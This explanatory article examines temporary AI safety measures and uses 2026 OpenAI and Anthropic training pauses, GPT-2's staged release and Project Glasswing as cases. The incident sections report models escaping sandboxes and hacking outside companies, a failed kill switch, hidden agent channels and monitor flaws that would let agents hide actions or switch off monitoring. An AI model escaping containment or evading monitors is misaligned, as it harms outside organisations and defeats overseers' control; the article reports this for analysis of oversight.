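# Reversible, time-limited AI safety commitments and how to weigh the risk that they are reversed

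## What counts as a reversible, time-limited AI safety commitment?

A reversible, time-limited AI safety commitment is a restriction that an AI developer or a government places on building or using AI systems to reduce danger, and that it expects to lift one day. A company might stop training a model for two weeks while it repairs its security, or let a few hundred people use a new system before releasing it to millions. A legislature might forbid a kind of AI until scientists agree on how to control it. Such measures usually sacrifice less than permanent bans, and they suit a field in which nobody knows how dangerous the next system will be. But if the restriction ends and development resumes, it may only have delayed the danger.

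Most of these measures concern frontier models, which are models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Developers first pretrain a model, which gives it general abilities by teaching it to predict text. Later, during reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. Both stages need computing power, or "compute", which comes from specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) cites an estimate that the compute behind machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, so a developer that pauses even briefly may fall behind.

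### The 2023 open letter

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter whose signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the six months to write shared safety protocols. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that other AI research and the use of products already on the market could continue, which made the request narrower than many people thought.

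Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and more than a thousand others signed the letter, and the number of signatures later passed 31,000. The pause did not happen. Six months on, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) said development was still charging ahead, but credited the letter with making deep fears about AI respectable. Voters expressed those fears in polls, the White House gathered company heads to make safety commitments, and regulators from Europe to China hurried to finish their rules. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused, because ChatGPT was spreading through offices and schools in the same months.

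The six-month pause found few defenders even among people who thought AI might destroy the world. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blog post on a debate held later in 2023, records that the organisers could not find one participant to argue for it, although many had signed the letter. The companies would probably need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so the pause might stop nothing. If it did stop something, chips would keep improving in the meantime, and the laboratories that obeyed would lose ground to those that did not. These objections are more to the pause's length and starting date than to pausing itself, and much depends on exactly what a measure stops and what ends it.

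### Kinds of measure

A pause is a temporary stop to a defined activity, such as training, internal use or release of a model. The activity can be quite narrow. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, but continued smaller-scale training and evaluations during the wider slowdown, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

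Restrictions on internal use apply before any customer sees a model. They have become more important because developers now use their own models to write code and run experiments for the next generation. Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026) reports that Anthropic has announced a 14-day wait before a newly trained frontier model may help develop its successors. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more advanced ones. The time limit applies to each model, but the rule itself has no announced end, and Anthropic could drop it at any time.

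In a staged release, the developer gives a few users access to a model first, then expands access in steps. It can also release some of the model's functions later than others. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI planned to make its Astra model available soon, but to limit the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first. It would then widen access through a programme for defensive security work. The restriction therefore ends at different times for different users, and may never fully end for some.

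Under a temporary government ban, a public authority rather than the company decides when to lift the restriction. A 2025 statement listed among the Future of Life Institute's open letters calls for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence. It would stay in force until scientists broadly agree that developers can build such a system safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supports the idea. The proposal doesn't bind any government, but it shows how a ban can be temporary without having an end date. It would end only when both conditions are met, which may never happen, so a temporary measure can last longer than it is needed as well as end too soon. Matthew Barnett, a participant in the 2023 debate, worried about temporary bans becoming permanent. Astral Codex Ten relays his examples, which include the ban on aboveground nuclear tests and several bans on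 genetic engineering.

The last kind may restrict nothing for years. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, describes "if-then commitments" in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute. Under such a commitment, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer delays deployment or development until certain protections are in place. His main example is a model that could advise a novice on building a chemical or biological weapon. The developer could release such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and could store it, even unreleased, only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

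The companies' commitments varied in how binding they were. OpenAI's framework, first published in 2023, originally ruled out further development of any model whose risk remained above "high" after safeguards. Anthropic committed to pause deployment and development as needed. Google's text allowed either a pause or additional protocols, such as better early-warning tests. In August 2026 OpenAI paused internal work on its Astra model that did not meet stricter security requirements, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in cybersecurity. Anthropic had by then withdrawn its pledge, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

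### How a measure ends

Lifting means any end of a safety measure, planned or not. A measure ends when its end date passes, its condition for ending is met, its author abandons it, or other people make it pointless.

A date is easy to check, but it isn't tied to the state of the safeguards. Some developers therefore use a date as a checkpoint. Anthropic, for instance, has delayed its next pretraining run until January and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by then, according to the Associated Press report in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

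Ending a commitment when a condition is met ties its end to its purpose, but somebody has to judge whether the condition has been met. OpenAI restarted its large reinforcement learning run on 28 August 2026 after putting new safety and security requirements in place. The company wrote those requirements and also decided that it had met them. Its decision may well have been right, but that is harder for an outsider to confirm than that six months have passed.

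Abandonment happens when whoever made the commitment decides that they no longer want the restriction, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge. The fourth way is less obvious because the measure may remain formally in force. If a company withholds a dangerous capability and a competitor then publishes a model that has it, the company can go on withholding the capability, but this no longer keeps it from anybody.

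How long a developer can act alone before this happens depends on its lead, the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, uses the phrase "burning a lead" for a developer that slows down on its own and uses the time for safety. That time is limited to the length of the lead, which may not be much if everyone is racing. Gan cites the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which judges that the leading country's closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader's frontier stopped advancing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the lead between American companies is rarely more than a few months. Carlsmith still thinks that even limited or temporary success at restraint can make a significant difference to safety.

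Much of the 2023 debate was about which of these endings to plan for. Supporters of what Astral Codex Ten calls a "surgical pause" wanted to pause just before AI became dangerous, for slightly less time than the lead over the rival. Alignment researchers (who work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) would then have advanced models to study, and the rival would still arrive second. This plan requires knowing how close the danger is and how large the lead is, and nobody reliably knows either. Supporters of a "regulatory pause" wanted the pause to last until governments had built an agency able to supervise frontier models. It would end when that condition was met, which could take a long time.

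A reversal is the lifting of a safety measure before the condition that would justify lifting it has been met. If OpenAI's safeguards were adequate on 28 August, the restart was not a reversal. Lifting a measure on its planned end date may or may not be a reversal. Had the laboratories paused in March 2023 and resumed in September without any shared safety protocols, they would have kept their word, but ending the pause would still have been a reversal because its purpose was to put those protocols in place. It is also a reversal when a rival's progress forces a careful developer to resume before its safety work is finished. The term therefore doesn't imply blame, only that the protection ended while the risk remained.

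### What can be undone and what cannot

"Reversible" describes the measure, even though the activity it holds back may be irreversible. The clearest case is the publication of model weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. A company that has decided not to publish its weights can do so at any time, but it cannot undo publication, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on their own machines. They can also undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, as the Carnegie Endowment primer points out. Theft has much the same effect as publication, except that the thief may keep the copy private. Knowledge is equally hard to take back. Once a more efficient training method has spread through the field, no later pause will confine it to one laboratory again.

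By contrast, a developer that offers access through its own servers keeps the weights and can narrow, suspend or restore that access. In 2026, OpenAI paused its own staff's access to a model built for long-running tasks after observing new kinds of failure, added monitoring and other safeguards, and then restored limited use (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). A training schedule is also reversible, since a developer can stop a run and resume it later, though this delays the work. Some consequences of access remain after it ends, however, because a user who has found a software flaw with a model's help still knows about the flaw after the account is closed.

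This difference determines how serious it is to lift a restriction too early. A developer that widens server access too early can narrow it again when trouble appears, but it can't recall weights it has published. Economists use the term option value for the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. A restriction on publishing weights has a lot of option value, because a developer that holds off can still publish later.

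### Hazard and the value of a measure

Comparing measures requires a way to express danger over time. Gan uses hazard, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of a catastrophe within the period is 1 − e^(−H), where e is about 2.718. With a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year, H is 0.12 and the probability is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The probability is below 12 percent because each month's hazard counts only if the earlier months have passed safely. The gap between H and the probability is much larger when H is high. For example, an H of 1.39 corresponds to a probability of 75 percent. H is useful because, if some months become safer or more dangerous, one can add up the monthly hazards again.

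Gan also separates two sources of danger, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State hazard comes from operating a model of a given capability and accumulates with each month of use. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far the frontier moves, regardless of how fast. A training pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues to accumulate. Limits on internal use and release can reduce some of that state hazard. Nobody has measured any of these hazards for AI, so the figures used in such risk models are judgments, and the 0.01 above is only an illustration.

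One of the three quantities needed to value a temporary measure is its benefit while in force, which is the cumulative hazard (H) it removes before it is lifted. If, purely for illustration, a measure halves the hazard for the first six months of the year with a hazard of 0.01 a month, H falls from 0.12 to 0.09, and the probability of catastrophe falls from about 11.3 to about 8.6 percent. This calculation assumes that the hazard returns to exactly 0.01 in the seventh month, as if there had never been a measure.

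The hazard may well not be 0.01 after a measure is lifted. The residual benefit is the part of the measure's protection that remains. Safety research is the main candidate, since a method for detecting misbehaviour developed during a pause continues to protect later models. Gan treats such knowledge as a stock that lowers all later hazard. An overhang may have the opposite effect. It consists of inputs, such as computing power, that build up during a pause and allow faster progress afterwards, and a large one could push the later hazard above 0.01.

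Reversal risk is the probability that a measure is reversed while it is still needed. If the author of the six-month measure drops it after three months, H is 0.105 and the probability of catastrophe is about 10 percent, so half of the gain is lost. More than half of the residual benefit may be lost, because three months of work on a safeguard that takes six can leave nothing usable. When the measure begins, nobody knows whether it will last three months or six, and the reversal risk determines how much weight to give each outcome.

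## What remained after AI companies restarted training they had paused?

OpenAI and Anthropic paused or postponed training or internal use of a model at least five times in 2026. Each time, the company said it wanted its safety work to catch up. These pauses are therefore good cases for studying which benefits last after a pause ends, although most of what outsiders know about them comes from the two companies.

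A small early case is OpenAI's suspension of its staff's access to a model built for long-running tasks. IT Brief New Zealand describes one instance of the behaviour OpenAI reported, in which the model found many stuck processes and issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end, but the command timed out. Several weeks after restoring limited use, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of its new controls. It had made the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned the controls to interrupt work less often. That is sensible if the interruptions were false alarms, but the controls in force some weeks after the pause were looser than the first version, and outsiders cannot check whether the change removed any protection.

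### The August pauses

OpenAI's August pause had two causes. Fortune (2026) reported that, in July, models OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and four services that OpenAI did not name. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra.

The July breach was partly a failure to act on warnings. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team had noticed a month earlier that agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) were reaching the internet without permission. When further signs appeared, on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response.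 A pause can give engineers time to improve containment, but they also needed a rule for how to respond when someone sees a model getting past it.

Right after the breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of executing code fairly quickly, then went through the remaining work item by item. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August and restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra*. Work on Astra had to meet the strictest security standard. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, and on 18 August a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move to environments that met the standard.

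During the pause, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations, other research, and its customer products. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher had peaked in mid-August, in records going back to January 2025. The count doesn't distinguish large experiments from small ones, so it is consistent with a real halt to the biggest runs. Some of what researchers learned in those weeks presumably went into the models they trained afterwards.

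OpenAI itself judged whether it could restart training. It required better isolation, wider monitoring and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, which sets out which safeguards each capability calls for, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Several of the new safeguards remained after the pause. Jobs that run model-written code now need stronger sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced the number of standing permissions. Monitoring changed the most. Before August, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as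 capable as its Sol model uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation, and whenever Astra uses tools.

In the new system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it generates. They pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators, which check the model's actions and reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This rule addresses the fault in July, when staff who were unsure could let an evaluation continue.

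Monitoring on this scale uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI has to supply that computing power for as long as the safeguard operates, whereas the burden of a two-week pause ends when the pause does. A team that is short of chips will therefore always have a reason to ask for less monitoring.

Anthropic took a different public position that month. It said that a pause on its most capable models would not be required if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But it had also stopped some training. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August 2026, it disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks,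 for several weeks. A month earlier, after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, the company had announced that its Claude models had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*. The two statements about pausing are consistent, because a company can pause particular environments while it continues training its most capable models elsewhere. The word "pause" therefore conveys little unless the reader knows what has stopped.

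### The escape of 20 September

On 20 September, soon after OpenAI's August repairs, a research model exploited a configuration error and escaped an environment that was not meant to be connected to the internet. It used its limited access to reach another company's chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) added that the "kill switch", the means of stopping a model in an emergency, had failed.

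Reports differ on the date of the escape. A wire story in NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* puts it on 2 September, but OpenAI's statement, which ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes in full, gives 20 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's post, which dates the restart to 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Eleven days before 1 October is 20 September, so the "2" in the wire story is probably a typo for "20". Some of the work may have stopped for less than 11 days, since OpenAI announced the general halt only in late September.

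The halt covered reinforcement learning, evaluation and internal use of the frontier models. The one large exception was red-teaming, in which OpenAI set teams of agents, formed from its most cyber-capable models, to look for ways out of its research environments. In the terms of the previous section, the pause stopped the step hazard of training a stronger model, while OpenAI knowingly accepted some state hazard by running the models it already had. It could hardly have tested the environments without them, because a weaker model may well miss a way out that the strongest model can find.

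The agents discovered previously unknown flaws in open-source software, ways to escape from virtual machines (simulated computers that keep a program away from the real one), and a hidden channel through which supposedly isolated agents could communicate. After July, OpenAI had cut many of the connections between its training systems and the internet but had kept some to services for measurement, record-keeping and identity checks. Business Standard quotes OpenAI's finding that "almost every one of these services" had vulnerabilities that gave the agents limited forms of internet access.

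This is evidence that the network part of the August repairs fell short. OpenAI had designed those controls so that one compromised job or service could not by itself open a path to the internet, but in September a single configuration error seems to have opened one. The environment may not yet have received all the new controls, since OpenAI was still moving work across in August. Even so, OpenAI had judged its safeguards good enough to resume frontier training, and it had to stop again in September.

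Monitoring seems to have held up better. OpenAI reports that the red-teaming agents found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". The word "trivially" does not rule out routes that take more effort, and OpenAI ran the campaign and wrote the summary itself. The harm was also smaller than in July, when models broke into several companies' systems. One incident before the August safeguards and one after are too few to tell whether the safeguards made the difference.

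By OpenAI's own test, the August restart was not a reversal, because OpenAI had met the requirements it had written. But the pause was meant to ensure that OpenAI could train these models without their escaping, and the escape suggests that it could not yet do so, at least in the environment in question. OpenAI could meet its requirements without achieving this because it was much easier to check whether the controls were installed than whether they would hold against a capable model. The red-teaming in September provided some evidence on whether they would hold.

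### What stayed in place after 1 October

Before the restart, OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened its network restrictions, and improved its monitoring and its means of shutting models down. On 9 November it also introduced Control Room, which OpenAI's *Safety* page describes as a new way to track and stop AI workloads. If the emergency stop did fail in September, Control Room is the change most worth following.

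The most visible change is that frontier models now train without live internet access. OpenAI built what it calls an offline world, a large indexed collection of stored web pages and simulated services in which models can learn to browse, search and use applications. OpenAI introduced it some time after July, and must have done so before the September pause, because it describes the model as escaping from the offline world on 20 September. The pause therefore strengthened the containment of an existing system, although much of the press treated the offline world as a result of the pause.

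OpenAI's restriction on internet access has no end date. The company will keep it until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that OpenAI didn't say what those improvements would look like. The restriction outlasted an 11-day pause but is also temporary, and because outsiders don't know the condition for lifting it, they won't be able to tell whether OpenAI does so too early.

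There are reasons to expect pressure on OpenAI's plan to train its advanced models without internet access. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), a Greek report, relays a post from an anonymous OpenAI security engineer. He explained that training draws on many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers constantly build and change the environments, which makes them hard to seal off. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in practice mean moving the research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the safety gain would justify the burden for a company that did this alone.

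Two things make a return to live access less likely than these remarks suggest. First, OpenAI has already paid to build a usable offline world, so it would save less by going back. Second, InfoCom reports that Anthropic had begun to limit its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. While both companies accept the same restriction, it puts each at less of a disadvantage to the other.

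OpenAI also changed how it decides whether a training run may continue. On 28 September, during the pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that a developer should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The post called such cases an aspiration, but by 23 October OpenAI was referring to "the safety cases we use" to decide whether training can go ahead. It had also made red-teaming with large amounts of computing power a part of them.

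According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the accompanying guidelines include a check of training data for tasks that reward cheating, records of agents' activity that nobody can alter afterwards, and a monitor that automatically pauses a run before it leads to harm. They cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, adds a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it moves to outside users. OpenAI's own bodies may check these decisions, with its Safety Advisory Group reviewing them and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board overseeing them.

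One repair also protects people outside OpenAI. While testing its defences, the company found a serious flaw in a data compression tool that much popular web software uses. The tool's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They have since released one and published a public record of the flaw, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Outsiders can confirm this repair, which they cannot do for most of the other repairs, and the update will keep protecting everyone who installs it, whatever OpenAI does next.

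### What METR and Redwood Research found

Two research groups carried out the only outside examination of OpenAI's monitoring from this period. METR, which measures the capabilities and risks of AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, each sent one person. Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe the work in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. From 21 July to 11 August, they could read OpenAI's code, the monitors' instructions and internal documents, and interview about a dozen researchers and engineers. They wanted to know how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored, and whether an agent could in principle disable or get around the monitors.

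METR found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring system. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their recent actions from monitoring. Another was a potential way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape their restrictions and do anything that the person running them was allowed to do. Two settings could also switch monitoring off for new agents. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports METR's estimate that the system could monitor only about 75 to 94 percent of the internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models.

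An agent could have used these weaknesses, but the two researchers don't claim that any did. They describe the system as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI was expanding its monitoring during their visit, and they did not evaluate the changes, so their findings are a baseline for judging the August repairs. OpenAI told them that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood say they have not verified this. In November OpenAI wrote that it monitors all internal deployments that use tools. If so, much of the gap in coverage has closed, but this is OpenAI's own claim, whereas the July figure comes from outsiders.

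The terms of the review limited what the public could learn from it. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while everyone else got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers were not free to disclose such removals, though they had been in some earlier evaluations. The researchers expect more openness in future. Some secrecy is reasonable when a document explains how to evade a security system, but readers of the summary have to take the seriousness of the flaws partly on trust.

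### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

During the September pause, OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer version of Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. It has not resumed the rollout. KTVU reports that the company spoke of balancing the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour, meaning that the model could do more but did not reliably stay within what people had permitted it to do.

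Training resumed on 1 October, but GPT-6.1 Astra remained unreleased. On 18 November OpenAI still cited it as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised cybersecurity model, on 5 November, but there is no sign up to the end of November that it has released GPT-6.1 Astra or a general-purpose successor to the public.

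This is some evidence that OpenAI treats restarting training and releasing a model as separate decisions, with a higher bar for release. A company that only wanted to be seen pausing could easily have released everything at once in October. But the model still exists, and OpenAI has to protect its weights from theft. OpenAI has described its condition for release only in general terms and can release the model whenever it likes. The delay will have a lasting benefit if the extra months produce a version that stays within its permissions. If OpenAI eventually releases much the same model because a rival has published a similar one, the only benefit will be the extra time.

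### Anthropic's postponed run

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Among that year's delays to a single training run, it was the longest whose length was stated. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei attributed the decision to a higher standard of safety and denied that an incident, or a credible concern that one had occurred, had prompted it. OpenAI's pauses, by contrast, began after something had gone wrong.

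*Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) gives the fullest account of the essay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, to make the weights harder to steal, and plans to move more research into similar environments. It is also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, which Claude helps to write. Before it adopts major new training methods, it is checking whether they would make models less safe or harder to monitor. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime.

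Anthropic says that it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but this number is hard to interpret because it doesn't distinguish trivial faults from serious ones. Anthropic had already fixed those issues and moved its first dozens of employees when it announced the delay, so at least some of the work did not depend on the announcement. For any of these pauses, repairs that the company would have made anyway shouldn't count as benefits of the pause. The delay does mean that the next model will not begin training until more of the work is complete, and senior engineers may also be easier to spare when they have no large run to prepare for.

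The same announcement introduced the 14-day wait before staff may use a newly trained model for research on its successors. The wait gives them time to examine the model before relying on it to build the next one, but doesn't itself repair anything. Its value depends on what they do in that time and whether a bad result would make them wait longer. Unlike the six weeks, which will happen only once, the wait will apply to every new model.

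WPXI reports that Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and asks for it to slow down enough for safety to keep up. How large a concession six weeks is depends on how fast the work is going. After examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI now helps. At that rate, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier. AI can help with safety work too, so the delay may also do more for safety, provided that Anthropic really spends the time on it.

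Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on the "costly delays" to internal and commercial launches, including a hold on general release. Anthropic's shares, which had been listed for less than two weeks, rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. A single day's price can move for many reasons, but this rise doesn't support the idea that shareholders will always punish a company for slowing down. They may react differently if the delay extends past January and a rival releases a better model.

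### Repairs, habits and time

The software patches are the most durable gains from these pauses. Nobody has to renew a patch each month, and OpenAI would have no reason to undo one, even in a hurry. But the patches only block routes that current models can find. OpenAI's environments looked adequate in August until a model found a way through, and a stronger model may find flaws that the September red-teaming missed. So the computing power OpenAI has reserved for continuous red-teaming may matter more in the long run than any single patch, if the company keeps reserving it.

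The new defaults are less certain to last. Offline training, monitoring of all tool use and safety reviews between stages either outlasted the pauses that produced them or were introduced soon after, and they cover later models as well as the ones that caused the problems. But each is a daily burden, and a company can weaken them gradually without announcing that it has dropped a commitment, for example by narrowing what counts as tool use or raising the threshold for an alarm. The controls on OpenAI's long-running model became less intrusive within weeks, though the reasons may have been good. Anthropic can also move the staff it reassigned to safety work back to their previous work.

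The pauses also gave the companies more time before training stronger models. OpenAI stopped using reinforcement learning to strengthen its most capable models for two weeks in August and 11 days in September, and Anthropic will not pretrain its next model before January. Once training restarts, the move to a stronger model is safer only to the extent that the repairs and defaults have reduced its risks.

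Almost all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. They chose what to stop, wrote the conditions for restarting, decided that they had met them, and reported the results. Their reports still have some value as evidence, because OpenAI disclosed embarrassing facts, including ignored warnings, a second escape and vulnerabilities in almost all of the connections it had left open. It has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and they can check its account against their own records. But the updated compression tool is the only repair that anyone can inspect without OpenAI's permission, and the only outside review of OpenAI's monitoring describes the system as it was before the August pause.

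## What do staged releases and temporary bans leave behind once access widens?

Staged releases and temporary bans usually limit who can use a model that already exists, whereas a training pause delays the creation of a stronger one. A staged release gives early users a head start. If the model is good at finding flaws in software, for example, a company with early access can find and repair flaws in its own code before criminals get the same tool. Once access widens, those repairs are the only protection left, so a company that did nothing with its early access is no safer than one that never had it.

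A ban that shuts out everyone doesn't give defenders this head start, because they lose the tool along with attackers. The time is therefore mostly useful for improving the model's safeguards or changing the terms on which the developer offers it.

### GPT-2 in 2019

The best-known early staged release is that of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI worried people might use to mass-produce convincing false text. OpenAI published it in four sizes over nine months in 2019: 124 million parameters (weights) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, the intervals allowed the company to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim as gaining time to test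 for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

OpenAI and four research institutions studied GPT-2 during its staged release. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its output, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the previous version. The small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the full model's text. In August it had estimated that a useful detector would need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate, so detection was still an unsolved problem when the staged release ended.

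OpenAI also watched for misuse of the smaller versions. It saw some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no actual instances. In November it concluded that there was no strong evidence of misuse so far, though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The staged release may have contributed little to this result, because GPT-2's output was often incoherent and OpenAI expected more misuse once such models became reliable.

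Other groups were meanwhile catching up. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. None of them had yet published a full-size model. Hugging Face, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, had explicitly chosen similar staged releases, so OpenAI's restraint spread for a few months to groups it did not control. By November, however, others had released larger models, so withholding the full GPT-2 model no longer limited access much. OpenAI kept to its schedule mainly to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

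The release left behind a detector, a published description of the model's biases and a standard legal agreement for sharing unreleased models with researchers. The detector had a drawback, since anyone who had it could practise evading it. The example was probably worth more than any of these, because later developers copied the method, though not always successfully. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service in 2022 before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later. The same paper estimates that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

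### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Instead of releasing the model, the company started Project Glasswing, which gave access to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. In June, Anthropic began adding about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

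By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Outsiders can't tell how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners have fixed. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own software quietly, and those repairs don't appear in any public count, as Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out.

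The public figures cover open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws in this software by 2 November, according to Anthropic's (2026) dashboard. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic and these firms had reported 5,087 flaws, many of them without an independent check, to the maintainers of 680 projects. The maintainers had patched 629 of the reported flaws, or about 12 percent.

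In May the number patched was 97, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026), so maintainers have since patched about a hundred a month. At that pace they would need nearly four years for the remaining 4,458. The actual time could differ because some of the reports are false alarms, maintainers will decide that some flaws aren't worth fixing, and the pace may change. Still, the estimate suggests that a head start of a few months is far too short for open-source software unless repairs speed up.

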